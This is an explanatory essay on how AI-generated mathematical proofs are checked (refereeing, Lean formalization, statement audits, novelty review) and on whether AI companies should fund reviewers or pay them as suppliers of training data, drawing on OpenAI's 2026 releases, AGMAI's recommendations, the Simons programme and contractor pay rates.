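# Whether AI companies should pay mathematicians who check AI-generated proofs, and what happens when that checking becomes training data

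## How AI-generated proofs are checked, and who does the checking

An AI-generated proof is a mathematical argument written by an AI model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI companies, began publishing proofs of problems that had been open for a decade or more, and in October OpenAI published several hundred at once. Someone then has to check whether each proof is correct and new. The work is slow, few people can do it for any given problem, and most of them work for universities. Mathematicians and companies now disagree about whether the companies owe anything for this work and what they may do with reviewers' corrections and comments.

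### What a proof is, and what a referee does

A proof starts from accepted facts and arrives at the theorem through steps that each follow from earlier ones by logic alone. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and adds them to get 2(a + b), which is again twice a whole number. Trying examples, however many, would not prove it. Research proofs work the same way but can run to hundreds of pages, and mathematicians skip steps that they expect a specialist to fill in, which is where errors tend to be. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument eventually filled more than 500 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI.

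When a mathematician submits a paper to a journal, the editor asks one or more specialists, called referees, to read it and advise whether to publish it. The referees are supposed to judge whether the paper is correct, original and important. Reviewing a long technical paper can take years, as the mathematician Melissa Lee points out in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

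Refereeing is more recent than its reputation suggests. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history by a forensic psychiatrist who writes as an outsider to mathematics, dates the first written referee reports to the 1830s and notes that *Nature* has required them for every paper only since 1973. Fukui also cites testimony that referees check less than outsiders imagine. The mathematician Nathanson thought that most papers in refereed journals had not really been scrutinized by a referee. Interviews with editors of leading journals show that they first ask for quick opinions on a paper's importance, and that the later check of correctness does not guarantee that the paper is right.

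Refereeing can work very well. In 1993 Nick Katz's questions as a referee exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2), and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later. Few papers are checked that closely. In autumn 2026 the startup Axiom Math translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which spans tens of thousands of pages, into a form that a computer can check. In the process, Quanta Magazine reports, the company found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

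Journals traditionally do not pay referees. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes editors and referees as working "voluntarily and largely without credit". He calls the job essential to the profession, but says colleagues rank it below proving theorems. The custom rests on an exchange in which referees usually draw a university salary, regard refereeing as an academic duty, and rely on colleagues to referee their papers in return. This assumes that authors and referees belong to one community, and that papers arrive about as fast as the community can read them.

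A company that releases hundreds of manuscripts in a day strains both assumptions. Tao expects AI-generated proofs to overwhelm a review system that depends on volunteers, and already sees signs of it. A public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős holds dozens of AI-generated submissions. A substantial number of them have no volunteer expert to vouch for them, and in several cases the submitters have said they are unqualified to judge the proof.

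### The layers of checking

Checking a proof involves several jobs, and computers have taken over one of them, checking the logic. A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its own language. The most important one here is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on. Translating a theorem and its proof into a proof assistant's language is called formalization, and it requires spelling out everything that an ordinary paper leaves to the reader. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the result and accepts or rejects it. Anyone can rerun the kernel, so readers no longer have to rely on the author's reputation or the referee's patience to trust the logic.

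The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, shows the difference between refereeing a proof and formalizing it. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined about 250 pages of argument with three gigabytes of computation. According to Fukui, after years of work the referees reportedly said they were "99% certain" but could not check all of the computations. Hales started a project to formalize the whole proof, which was completed in 2014 and confirmed that the proof was correct.

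That project took about eleven years. Formalization has since become much faster, because AI models now do most of it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in about 13 million lines of code. In November its researchers gave the time for the same job as 30 hours.

A kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement in the file. In the statement audit, a person has to judge whether that statement means the same as the original problem. Mistakes in the formal statement are easy to make. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also returns 0. A formal statement that uses either operation carelessly can be true for reasons that have nothing to do with the problem.

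Some audits are much harder than others. One paper in OpenAI's October collection concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) saw little room for trickery in that paper because the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A theorem that needs many new definitions takes much more reading to audit, because each definition can be subtly wrong. AI can help with this too. *Paper2Lean* (2026) presents a system that translates whole research papers into Lean, using specialized AI agents to write the statements, check their meaning and construct the proofs. Its developers tried it on 20 papers in mathematical optimization and still corrected the output by hand before releasing it.

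Someone also has to check whether a result is new, which neither the kernel nor the statement audit can establish. That person has to search the earlier literature and know the field well enough to recognize an old idea under a new name. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) uses AI readings to examine 38 groups of papers from OpenAI's October collection, and lists "rediscovery without citation" among the recurring patterns. Xie calls the paper's judgements of novelty provisional, and made no new literature search for some of the papers. Credit can also depend on a difference of days. On 22 September, a mathematician named Tanaka posted a solution to Naimark's problem, a question about operator algebras. OpenAI's collection, published two weeks later, included a paper that proved the same existence theorem with a less precise conclusion and acknowledged Tanaka's proof.

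Reading for understanding is the slowest job. Tao argues that a proof contributes to its field only once other mathematicians have digested it and can use its ideas in their own work. AI-written papers make this harder. In Tao's experience, they often dwell on trivialities and rush the new part. They also lack the small signs of struggle, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers of human-written papers where to slow down. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read the October paper on one of his favourite problems, and told her that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

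A proof can be fully checked before anyone explains it. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the argument. Within about a day, outsiders had rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and two organizations that maintain Lean and Mathlib had certified both the statement and the proof. At that point almost nobody could explain why the theorem was true, and Fukui observes that no one had yet written the argument out for human readers.

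Expert review here means a mathematician's reading of a proof to judge whether it is correct, new and properly credited. The reviewer can take the logic as settled if a formal proof exists and its statement has passed an audit, but has to check the logic too if there is no formal proof. In February 2026, OpenAI released attempts at ten research problems from a test called First Proof and described correctness as hard to establish without expert review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

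### The releases of August and October 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all of them open for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, staff prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the arguments, and the model then formalized each one. The collection ran to 249 pages. SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that Lean users write in place of a missing step. Outside mathematicians could therefore leave the logic to a computer when they read the ten papers. The programmer Simon Willison noted in his own *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that OpenAI had not disclosed how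 many problems it had tried without success.

On 6 October, OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts in a public repository, sorted into 372 groups of related results. This time the company did give the number of attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to something that OpenAI chose to publish. By the company's own count, which Leech and colleagues relay, 63% of the 372 problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. The groups vary in size, and one, on fluid flows that can carry out computations, contains nine closely related manuscripts.

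The papers cost far less to produce than to read. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. Some of the manuscripts run to 170 or 200 pages, and OpenAI supplied summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Outsiders had no access to the model, so readers could not ask it to explain a passage they didn't understand.

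OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, on 7 October, over a sign error, leaving 719. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that had needed repairs by 10 October, a rate they consider normal for frontier mathematics.

OpenAI reported that it had formalized 300 main results from the 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which cites The Verge. Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third. The 42% figure is better because both numbers behind it are given, though it compares results with manuscripts, and OpenAI has promised more formalizations. By that count, about 420 manuscripts had no computer check of their main result. OpenAI warns in its repository that such papers may still contain errors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

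Even the formalized papers had not been fully checked. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The repository's catalogue of formal proofs listed their review status as "unchecked". A formal proof may also cover less than the paper's title suggests. The manuscripts claim both the symmetric and general cases of the Mahler conjectures, which concern the volumes of convex shapes, but Xie found a formal proof only for the symmetric case.

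### Who pays, and who may reuse the work

Expert review produces written verdicts, corrections, rewritten arguments and comments, which AI companies can use to train models. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with chosen examples, ratings or rewards. One common method, as an OpenAI researcher explained to Scientific American, is to reward good behaviour and penalize bad. A mathematician's note that a proof fails at a particular line could be used in either stage. Today's models already depend heavily on such work, since, as Tao remarks, they learned their mathematics from theories that people spent centuries building and rebuilding.

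The disagreement is over who should bear the cost of checking and who may reuse the results. People differ on whether the cost should fall on the companies that publish the proofs, the universities that employ most of the people able to read them, or the reviewers. Reviewers bear much of it now, although OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in October to back a Simons Foundation programme that will fund some of the work. A particular issue with reuse is whether a company may train its next model on a reviewer's corrections without asking or paying the reviewer.

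## The case that companies should fund checking through independent bodies

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay, proposes that the companies pay for checking and that an independent body distribute the money. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) urges companies not to use mathematical results as marketing, because of the "substantial negative externalities" for mathematicians. An externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook example, and the usual remedy is to make the factory pay for the damage.

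### The externality argument

A company that announces a proof of a famous problem gains publicity, and perhaps customers and recruits, mostly before anyone outside the company has read the proof. The company pays for the computing, which is cheap. Specialists then spend days or weeks reading the proof, either in time paid for by their universities or in their own free time. The company can ignore the time this takes when it decides what to publish.

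Suppose, using invented figures, that a manuscript costs a company $1,000 to produce and brings it $3,000 worth of publicity, while a specialist spends a month, worth $10,000, reading it. The company comes out $2,000 ahead, so it publishes. When the specialist's time is included, the manuscript is worthwhile overall only if mathematics gains at least $8,000 from it, but the company has no financial reason to check whether it does. If the company had to pay for the reading, it would lose $8,000 on a manuscript that brought it only publicity, so it would have reason to hold the manuscript back or make it quicker to read.

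Mathematicians are free to ignore a claimed proof, but a doctoral student working on the same problem needs to know whether it is still open, and later authors need to know whether they can rely on the result. Each specialist also has a reason to wait for another to check the proof, since everyone benefits once someone has. For example, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October. *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the model had used +1 in one manuscript where the paper's own convention required −1, and that the other two relied on the same construction. Whoever finds such an error saves the readers of all three papers a good deal of work but receives no payment from them.

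A correct and useful proof also helps many people who paid nothing for it, which complicates the externality argument. A company that had to cover the full cost of reading might withhold results that specialists would value but newspapers would ignore. AGMAI, however, asks companies to release significant results as soon as possible, and objects to results that arrive before anyone understands them. The externality argument is therefore a better reason to make companies pay for the reading than to have them publish less.

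A charge changes what a company publishes only if it rises with the amount of reading each release creates. A single donation agreed after a release can pay for some reading, but it doesn't raise the cost of publishing the next manuscript.

### The Advisory Group and its recommendations

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Training had begun only on 28 August, and the pace had surprised the company's own mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had approached several outside mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead and invited others to join, according to the group's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Institute for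 Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the results.

Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that OpenAI's approach came in response to an open statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed. He says that the institute supplies technical, legal and communications help, and that members have signed nothing that limits their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality. He acknowledges that the nine members are not a representative sample of mathematicians and that the companies can ignore them, and he expects the companies to turn whatever the group says to their own advantage. In a comment under the post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that advice was worth the effort, since the companies could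 easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had cared about academic standards. Hairer's argument for taking part was that mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better can hardly complain afterwards.

AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September, eight days after announcing itself, and reported that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported them. The survey is reasonable evidence of what concerned mathematicians wanted that month, but weaker evidence about the profession as a whole, because people chose whether to reply and a plurality can be well under half. The questions were also about one situation, in which OpenAI had announced that many results existed without giving details.

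The recommendations rest on three principles:

1. Companies that produce significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible.
2. A company that releases substantial work without accompanying human understanding must take responsibility for ensuring that the understanding follows. It should provide significant support for this, including money.
3. Mathematicians should lead the effort to understand the results, and the companies should not direct it.

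The group also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. It offers the rest of its advice because companies are running these tests anyway.

AGMAI does not object to unpaid refereeing as such. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends the usual preprint, journal submission and talks. It calls for funding when the people who prompted the model do not understand the proof. A company could therefore avoid much of the expense by making sure its own mathematicians understand a proof before releasing it.

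For proofs that nobody yet understands, the advice has two steps. In Step I, the company itself should have a model search the literature for related ideas and cite them, rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, and formalize it as far as possible. AGMAI points out that language models make it easy to improve a first draft substantially, so there is little excuse for leaving that work to readers. The company can also do it most cheaply, which reduces the hours of work that someone has to fund. According to 凤凰网, Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, made a similar suggestion after the October release, that OpenAI publish the manuscripts verified in Lean first and release the others separately with a request for help.

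In Step II, AGMAI asks companies to fund the further human work needed to understand the results, absorb them into mathematics and find applications. That work includes crediting earlier ideas and improving the exposition where the models fall short, so the funding would cover at least part of expert review. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026), a short Spanish summary, describes the proposed funding as grants or fellowships, along with conferences run by outside nonprofits. 凤凰网 adds summer schools on complicated proofs and long-term collaborative research groups. The amount should depend on the importance and complexity of what the company has released. This makes the proposal similar to the charge that the externality argument calls for, though AGMAI sets no rate.

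AGMAI would have existing nonprofits with established grant procedures choose the projects, and it explicitly rules out the companies and itself. This follows from the third principle, because a company that hired reviewers directly could decide which of its results received attention and who examined them. It could send the best specialists to the theorems that would attract the most publicity, even if a less newsworthy paper contained a more useful method. An established foundation can weigh such papers against each other, and it can start sooner than a new body that first has to write its own rules.

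OpenAI accepted part of this advice. When it published the October manuscripts, it wrote that it had drawn on the recommendations and would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major AI results. But it put the papers in its own repository, although AGMAI had asked for repositories that no AI company controls. OpenAI said it was still exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community.

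### The $15 million programme

Nine days later, on 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of mathematics and basic science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field. Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) presented OpenAI's share as a response to its critics, including the Association for Human Mathematics.

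The $15 million is a mixture of money and other resources, and reports differ on how it is divided. EconoTimes wrote on 16 October that the announcements put OpenAI's contribution at $5 million but gave no figure for Anthropic's or the foundation's. In November 凤凰网, citing Anthropic's post on X, reported that Anthropic had also promised $5 million in funds, computing and access to its model Claude. EconoTimes cites only the foundation and OpenAI, so it probably had not used Anthropic's post. The November report is the better source for Anthropic's share because its figure comes from the donor.

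OpenAI's $5 million appears to be all cash, since 凤凰网 lists its models and computing as an addition. Subtracting the two companies' contributions from the $15 million total leaves $5 million for the foundation. The programme cannot have the full $15 million to spend, but if the foundation's share is also cash, it has $10 million plus whatever part of Anthropic's contribution is cash.

Computing and model access are useful to a reviewer, but they do not pay a salary. Anthropic's AI for Science programme already gives researchers free Claude credits, and the company's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) lists 20 partners in an expansion of the scheme. A dollar of credits at list price probably costs a company less to give than a dollar of cash. Still, a capable model might save a reviewer time by explaining an obscure passage or finding an earlier paper.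 Mathematicians will not receive all of this help, because the companies will offer their tools and computing to researchers whom the foundation supports, including some in other basic sciences.

The foundation will choose the recipients through a proposal process. EconoTimes reports that the money will support workshops, conferences and other activities where researchers can assess AI-assisted results, discuss how to use them and develop standards for review. According to 凤凰网, the foundation's president, David Spergel, insists that the mathematical community lead these discussions. The programme therefore closely follows AGMAI on who should decide.

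The programme differs from AGMAI on the amount of funding. The partners announced one total, and neither report describes a link between it and the number or difficulty of the manuscripts the companies publish. The programme can pay for some of the reading, but it gives the companies no new reason to release fewer unread proofs or make them easier to read.

The reported terms include no fee for individual mathematicians who review manuscripts. A researcher could apply with a project, and "other activities" might include paid time, but OpenAI had given no date for further details when EconoTimes reported the pledge. Four days after the announcement, the Simons Foundation opened applications for its *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026), with a deadline of 1 December. A reviewer could receive money from these grants only through an institute. The foundation's general scheme for institutes,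 *Targeted Grants to Institutes*, excludes organizations without a physical space. A similar rule in the new programme would exclude a scattered group of specialists who reviewed manuscripts online.

### Paid reviewers at Mathlib

One independent body already hires reviewers. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, grew through volunteers who wrote contributions and reviewed each other's work, but the number of volunteers limited how fast it could grow. The Mathlib Initiative now hires professional reviewers and builds tools to speed up the process, according to Renaissance Philanthropy (2025), the nonprofit that houses it. Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million in 2025 to the initiative and a second project, a new interface for Lean.

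The arrangement has the structure AGMAI wants. A donor supplies the money, a nonprofit employs the staff, and the people who submit work do not choose or pay their reviewers. It also shows that a field with a strong volunteer tradition can accept paid reviewing when volunteers can no longer keep up.

Mathlib's review system is a less exact model for the October manuscripts. Everything in Mathlib is in one formal language, and the kernel has already checked the logic, so reviewers can concentrate on whether the definitions are right and whether later contributors will be able to build on them. A small permanent staff can do that for many areas of mathematics. Judging whether a proof in the October manuscripts is new, however, may require one of the few people who know that part of the literature, and no foundation could keep such a person on staff for every subject. Salaried reviewers would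 suit statement audits better, because much of that work depends on knowing Lean and its pitfalls. Novelty checks would still need specialists for short periods.

Mathlib also differs in where its money comes from. Gerko's gift relieves a shortage of reviewers, but submitters don't pay for the review their work requires. If philanthropists funded all expert review, AI companies could keep releasing proofs while others paid to have them checked.

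### Whether the money is enough, and whether it reaches reviewers

The first objection to the Simons programme is that it is small relative to the amount of work. OpenAI's pledge comes to about $7,000 for each manuscript in the October release, not counting later ones. Simons Foundation's *New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York* (2026) describes a scheme that will pay for more than 120 early-career posts. At the same cost per post, the programme's $15 million would support about 26 people, each with about 28 of the October manuscripts to read. This overstates what the programme can do, because part of the $15 million is not money.

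Other grants support the same conclusion. XTX Markets, a trading firm, has committed $31.5 million to the AI for Math Fund, which supports AI tools for mathematics. That is about twice the $15 million the three partners have promised for dealing with the tools' results. Individual grants from the fund run from $100,000 to $1 million for one to two years of work, according to Renaissance Philanthropy. At the top rate, $15 million would pay for 15 projects.

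The objection is weaker if most manuscripts do not need a full reading. Some matter only to a handful of people, and formal proofs will spare readers part of the work on others. A foundation that concentrated on the 20 or 30 most important results could do a lot with $10 million. But the companies have kept publishing, and a fixed sum looks smaller relative to the work with each major release. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, appeared five weeks after the pledge.

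The other objection is that grants for workshops do not pay reviewers. This is true of the programme so far, but how much it matters depends on who does the reviewing. Professors already have salaries, but they usually lack time and credit for the work. A week at a workshop gives them some time, and colleagues to share the checking of a long proof, but it does little about credit. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard a week after the Simons announcement, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for resources for shared work and "recognition of the work involved". It urges departments to change how they evaluate and hire people, and acknowledges that many of its proposals may put greater burdens on faculty for a while.

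The objection is much stronger for researchers on short contracts or without a university post. A travel grant covers the train and the hotel, but the weeks of reading before and after the workshop are unpaid. Workshops are also likely to favour famous theorems, because organizers need a subject that will attract participants. A 170-page manuscript on a minor problem may never get a workshop, although someone may still need to know whether it is right.

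The fellowships and long-term research groups in AGMAI's proposal would deal with this better because they pay for time. Grants that release a professor from teaching for a term would also help, as would short contracts for specialists alongside a permanent staff like Mathlib's. The Simons Foundation could fund any of these through a proposal process if it made reviewers' pay an eligible expense.

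## The case for paying reviewers as suppliers of training data

Another argument for payment is based on what the company gains, rather than on the harm to mathematicians that the externality argument cites. A reviewer who finds a false step in an AI-generated proof leaves a record that the company could use to train or test its next model. If the company uses that record, the argument goes, it owes the reviewer what it would owe any other supplier, even if the release harmed nobody.

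The two arguments can imply different payments for the same review. Suppose a specialist spends a month on a 170-page manuscript and reports only that it is correct. The externality argument supports a month's pay, while the supplier argument supports paying whatever the verdict is worth to the company, which may be much less. A reader who notices a wrong sign in ten minutes would be owed very little for the time, but the correction may be valuable to the company. Under the supplier argument, a company that never used reviewers' comments would owe them nothing, however long they had worked.

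### The comparison with paid contractors

AI companies already buy judgements of mathematical work. Mercor, a San Francisco firm that finds experts for AI developers, advertises much of this work. In its *Mathematics Research Collaborator (Part-time)*, a 2026 advertisement for a post at "a leading AI lab", the first duty is to evaluate research papers for correctness, novelty and rigour, which is nearly a journal referee's job. Another Mercor advertisement, *Mathematics Domain Expert* on jobRxiv, is dated 31 October 2026, three and a half weeks after OpenAI's large release. It lists "expert review" as a duty, which includes catching gaps in proofs and arguments that "would not survive peer review".

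A mathematician could do this work for Mercor and be paid by the hour. The same person could find the same kind of gap in one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, describe it on a public website and earn nothing. If OpenAI then trained a model on the description, it would get for free something that AI companies normally pay for.

The comparison is close but not exact, because a contractor answers the client's questions in the form the client needs, while a public commenter may write only that a lemma looks wrong. Collas (2026), a mathematician at Kyoto University, reports in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that companies got disappointing results from training on published papers and forums such as MathOverflow, and had to commission new material from mathematicians. Collas attributes this only to unnamed "practitioners". If this is right, companies pay contractors partly because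 public writing is a poor substitute for their work, and a contractor's rate overstates what most public comments are worth.

Corrections to a company's own proofs may be an exception. They concern mistakes its model made on previously unsolved problems, and a contractor who grades answers to prepared questions will seldom see such mistakes.

### Data as labor

In 2018, before AI models could write research proofs, the economists Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues made a general version of this argument in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* Companies usually treat the data people produce online as capital, a by-product of browsing and shopping that firms may collect, own and profit from. If data is instead treated as labor, it belongs to the people who produce it, and paying them encourages them to produce more and take more care. The researchers concede that this contrast is too simple, because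 computing power, programmers and the firms' own record-keeping also create value. Contributors would therefore receive only a share of the proceeds.

The case for the proposal is partly about fairness and partly about efficiency. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues argue that companies that avoid paying for data either give the work to people who know little about the subject or coax knowledgeable people into giving free feedback while they use a website. One of their examples is the language app Duolingo. Unpaid proof checking has a similar weakness, since the work goes to whoever has a free week rather than whoever can best read the manuscript.

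In an extract from their book *Radical Markets*, the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl blame the persistently low price of data on monopsony, a market in which one buyer is dominant enough to hold prices down. They argue that the large platforms keep the wage for data at zero, apart from the free services users receive in return. A single user cannot bargain, because Facebook would not notice the loss of one person's data.

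Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues support this with an experiment that randomly varied pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The elasticity of labour supply (the percentage change in work offered when pay changes by 1%) was well below one. A buyer who cut pay by 10% would therefore lose less than 10% of the work, so low pay made financial sense.

Monopsony only partly explains mathematicians' position. Several firms compete to hire people who can judge a proof, and they pay far more than zero. A public correction earns nothing because the reviewer posts it before any buyer has made an offer. Reviewers also get a worse trade of data for services than Facebook users do, since readers of the October manuscripts could not use the model that wrote them. Collas notes that OpenAI offers 100,000 scientists free access to other models, but a general offer to academics gives nobody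 a particular reason to check a proof.

Posner and Weyl propose a data labor union that would bargain for its members, certify the quality of their work and help them develop their careers. If a company refused to pay, members could stop supplying data. *Data Leverage* (2020) describes later research on how people might withhold their data, or redirect it, to make a company change its practices. Specialists in one branch of mathematics would be easier to organize than millions of Facebook users and much harder to replace. But while Facebook users who log off for a day mostly hurt Facebook, a strike by reviewers would also deprive their colleagues of corrections.

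The original proposal was mainly about users of online services, and a mathematician who writes to warn colleagues about an error is not in that position. Later work extended the idea. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) adopts a definition of data labor as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation", and counts work by writers, artists and programmers that companies later collect for training. Public corrections fit this definition, but so does every mathematics paper on the internet. The definition alone therefore gives no reason to pay the reviewer of a proof before the people whose theorems the model used to find the proof.

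### The market for expert data work

The comparison with contractors has become much stronger since 2023, because the market has moved from exercises to research. That year the mathematical physicist Peter Woit came across an advertisement from Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online studies, offering £20 to £25 an hour for tasks in Lean 3, an earlier version of the Lean proof assistant. Nobody outside seemed to know who the client was. *A Mathematics AI Factory?* (Woit, 2023) relays comments from Lean users who said that the rate had since risen to $40 and that participants had signed a form forbidding them to discuss the problems. One task was to formalize a proof that if sin x = 1, then x is π/2 plus a multiple of 2π.

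In February 2025 recruiters for two projects approached Lars Ericson, a Lean user, with offers of piecework. Ericson (2025), in *Piecework jobs creating Lean 4 training corpora for LLMs*, published the terms:

- Snorkel AI, a data company, offered $50 for each accepted "Stumper", a graduate-level problem that an AI model failed to solve, and $20 for reviewing another contributor's problem.
- Kili Technology, working for the nonprofit Project Numina, offered $15 or $45 for a Lean proof of a school competition problem, depending on the competition. People who checked the proofs would get $30 for every ten.

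Both projects treated reviewing as a separate job and paid less for it than for writing. In the second, several organizations stood between the funder and the mathematicians. XTX Markets had given Project Numina €3 million, Numina worked through Kili, and Kili paid contributors through the freelance website Upwork, which kept 10%.

Ericson passed Kili's entry test by having an AI model, DeepSeek R1, write the three sample proofs, which took him about half an hour. At $15 per proof, that pace would have earned him $90 an hour. Kili prohibited using AI to write the proofs, and Ericson doubted he could earn a decent hourly rate without it. Piece rates like this suited work that was already becoming easy to automate.

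Companies then began to spend much more on professional judgement, because a computer can test whether a program runs but not whether a financial analysis is good. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the firms that recruit these professionals, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor, founded in 2023, was worth $10 billion by October 2025, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The company says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, and 凤凰网 names OpenAI and Anthropic as past or present customers.

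Mercor seeks mathematicians at several levels. Mercor's *Mathematics PhD Student / Postdoc / Recent Graduate* was open to people near the start of their careers, while Mercor's *[Hiring] Mathematics Expert* sought people who had published in top journals. Mercor's *Pure Mathematics Research Expert (PhD) is no longer accepting applications* describes the firm's permanent pool of people with graduate degrees or equivalent experience. Members of the pool grade model-written proofs by checking, among other things, whether each step follows and whether the cited theorems apply.

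| Mercor's terms in 2026 | Main work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent pool (Mercor) | Grading model-written proofs, writing problems | $40–$75, paid on most past contracts |
| Doctoral students, postdocs, recent graduates (Mercor) | Training models on advanced problems | $60–$85 |
| Research collaborators (Mercor) | Reviewing research papers and model outputs | $80–$110 |
| Authors published in top journals (Mercor) | Evaluating proofs, finding subtle errors | $90–$150 |

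The first row is the best evidence of what people earn, because it describes past contracts, while the other rows describe offers. The October advertisement for senior mathematicians gives a salary of $180,000 to $280,000, although the work is part-time. If those are full-time equivalents, they come to about $90 to $140 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, in line with the table's higher rates. Other firms advertise similar rates. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median advertised rate for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90 an hour on 4 December 2026, and the medians for individual firms ran from $37 to $114. These figures include jobs that don't require a doctorate.

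The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) calculated that OpenAI's $5 million pledge would buy perhaps seven days of an expert consultant's time for each October manuscript. The same $7,000 per manuscript would buy 64 to 88 hours at the research collaborator's rate. That might be enough to check a short paper in a familiar area, but hardly one of the 200-page manuscripts.

The work is less secure than the hourly rate makes it look. 凤凰网 reports that a writer named Katya had been on her first Mercor project for two days when it stopped, and it was later cancelled. Her managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client". Mercor now promises mathematicians in its pool that each project listing will name the client, but it warns that they may wait months for an invitation. It also cannot hire people on H-1B visas, which many foreign academics in the United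 States hold, so mathematicians on those visas can correct proofs for free but cannot be paid to do so through Mercor.

### A labour theory of mathematics

Mathematicians rarely sell their results, so it is not obvious what their work is worth or how they receive that worth. In *A critique of the mathematical economy*, Gutiérrez (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Bristol, applies the labour theory of value, on which Karl Marx built his account of capitalism. Gutiérrez treats every definition, proof, counterexample and literature review as a commodity. He defines its true value as the time an average mathematician would need to produce it, and its use value as coming from later work that relies on it. Because mathematicians give their results away, they receive the value through favourable referee reports, publications and prizes instead of payment.

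On this account, a reviewer's correction has true value because it takes skilled time, and use value because later readers rely on it. But it seldom leads to a publication or prize, so the reviewer gets little of that value back. Gutiérrez also observes that a mathematical result enters the capitalist economy when someone uses it to develop a technology. Training a commercial model on a correction would be a direct example. The product would then depend partly on labour for which the reviewer received neither money nor academic credit.

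The theory is more useful for describing this gap than for setting a fee. Most economists explain prices by supply and demand rather than labour time. A fee based on average labour time would also fall whenever AI made checking faster, even if companies valued the corrections as much as before. Posner and Weyl also discuss Marx, but they cite the economist John Roemer's finding that employers who have to compete for workers are very unlikely to hold wages down as Marx predicted. That finding is a reason to expect better pay, even without a union, for mathematicians who can sell their judgement to several firms.

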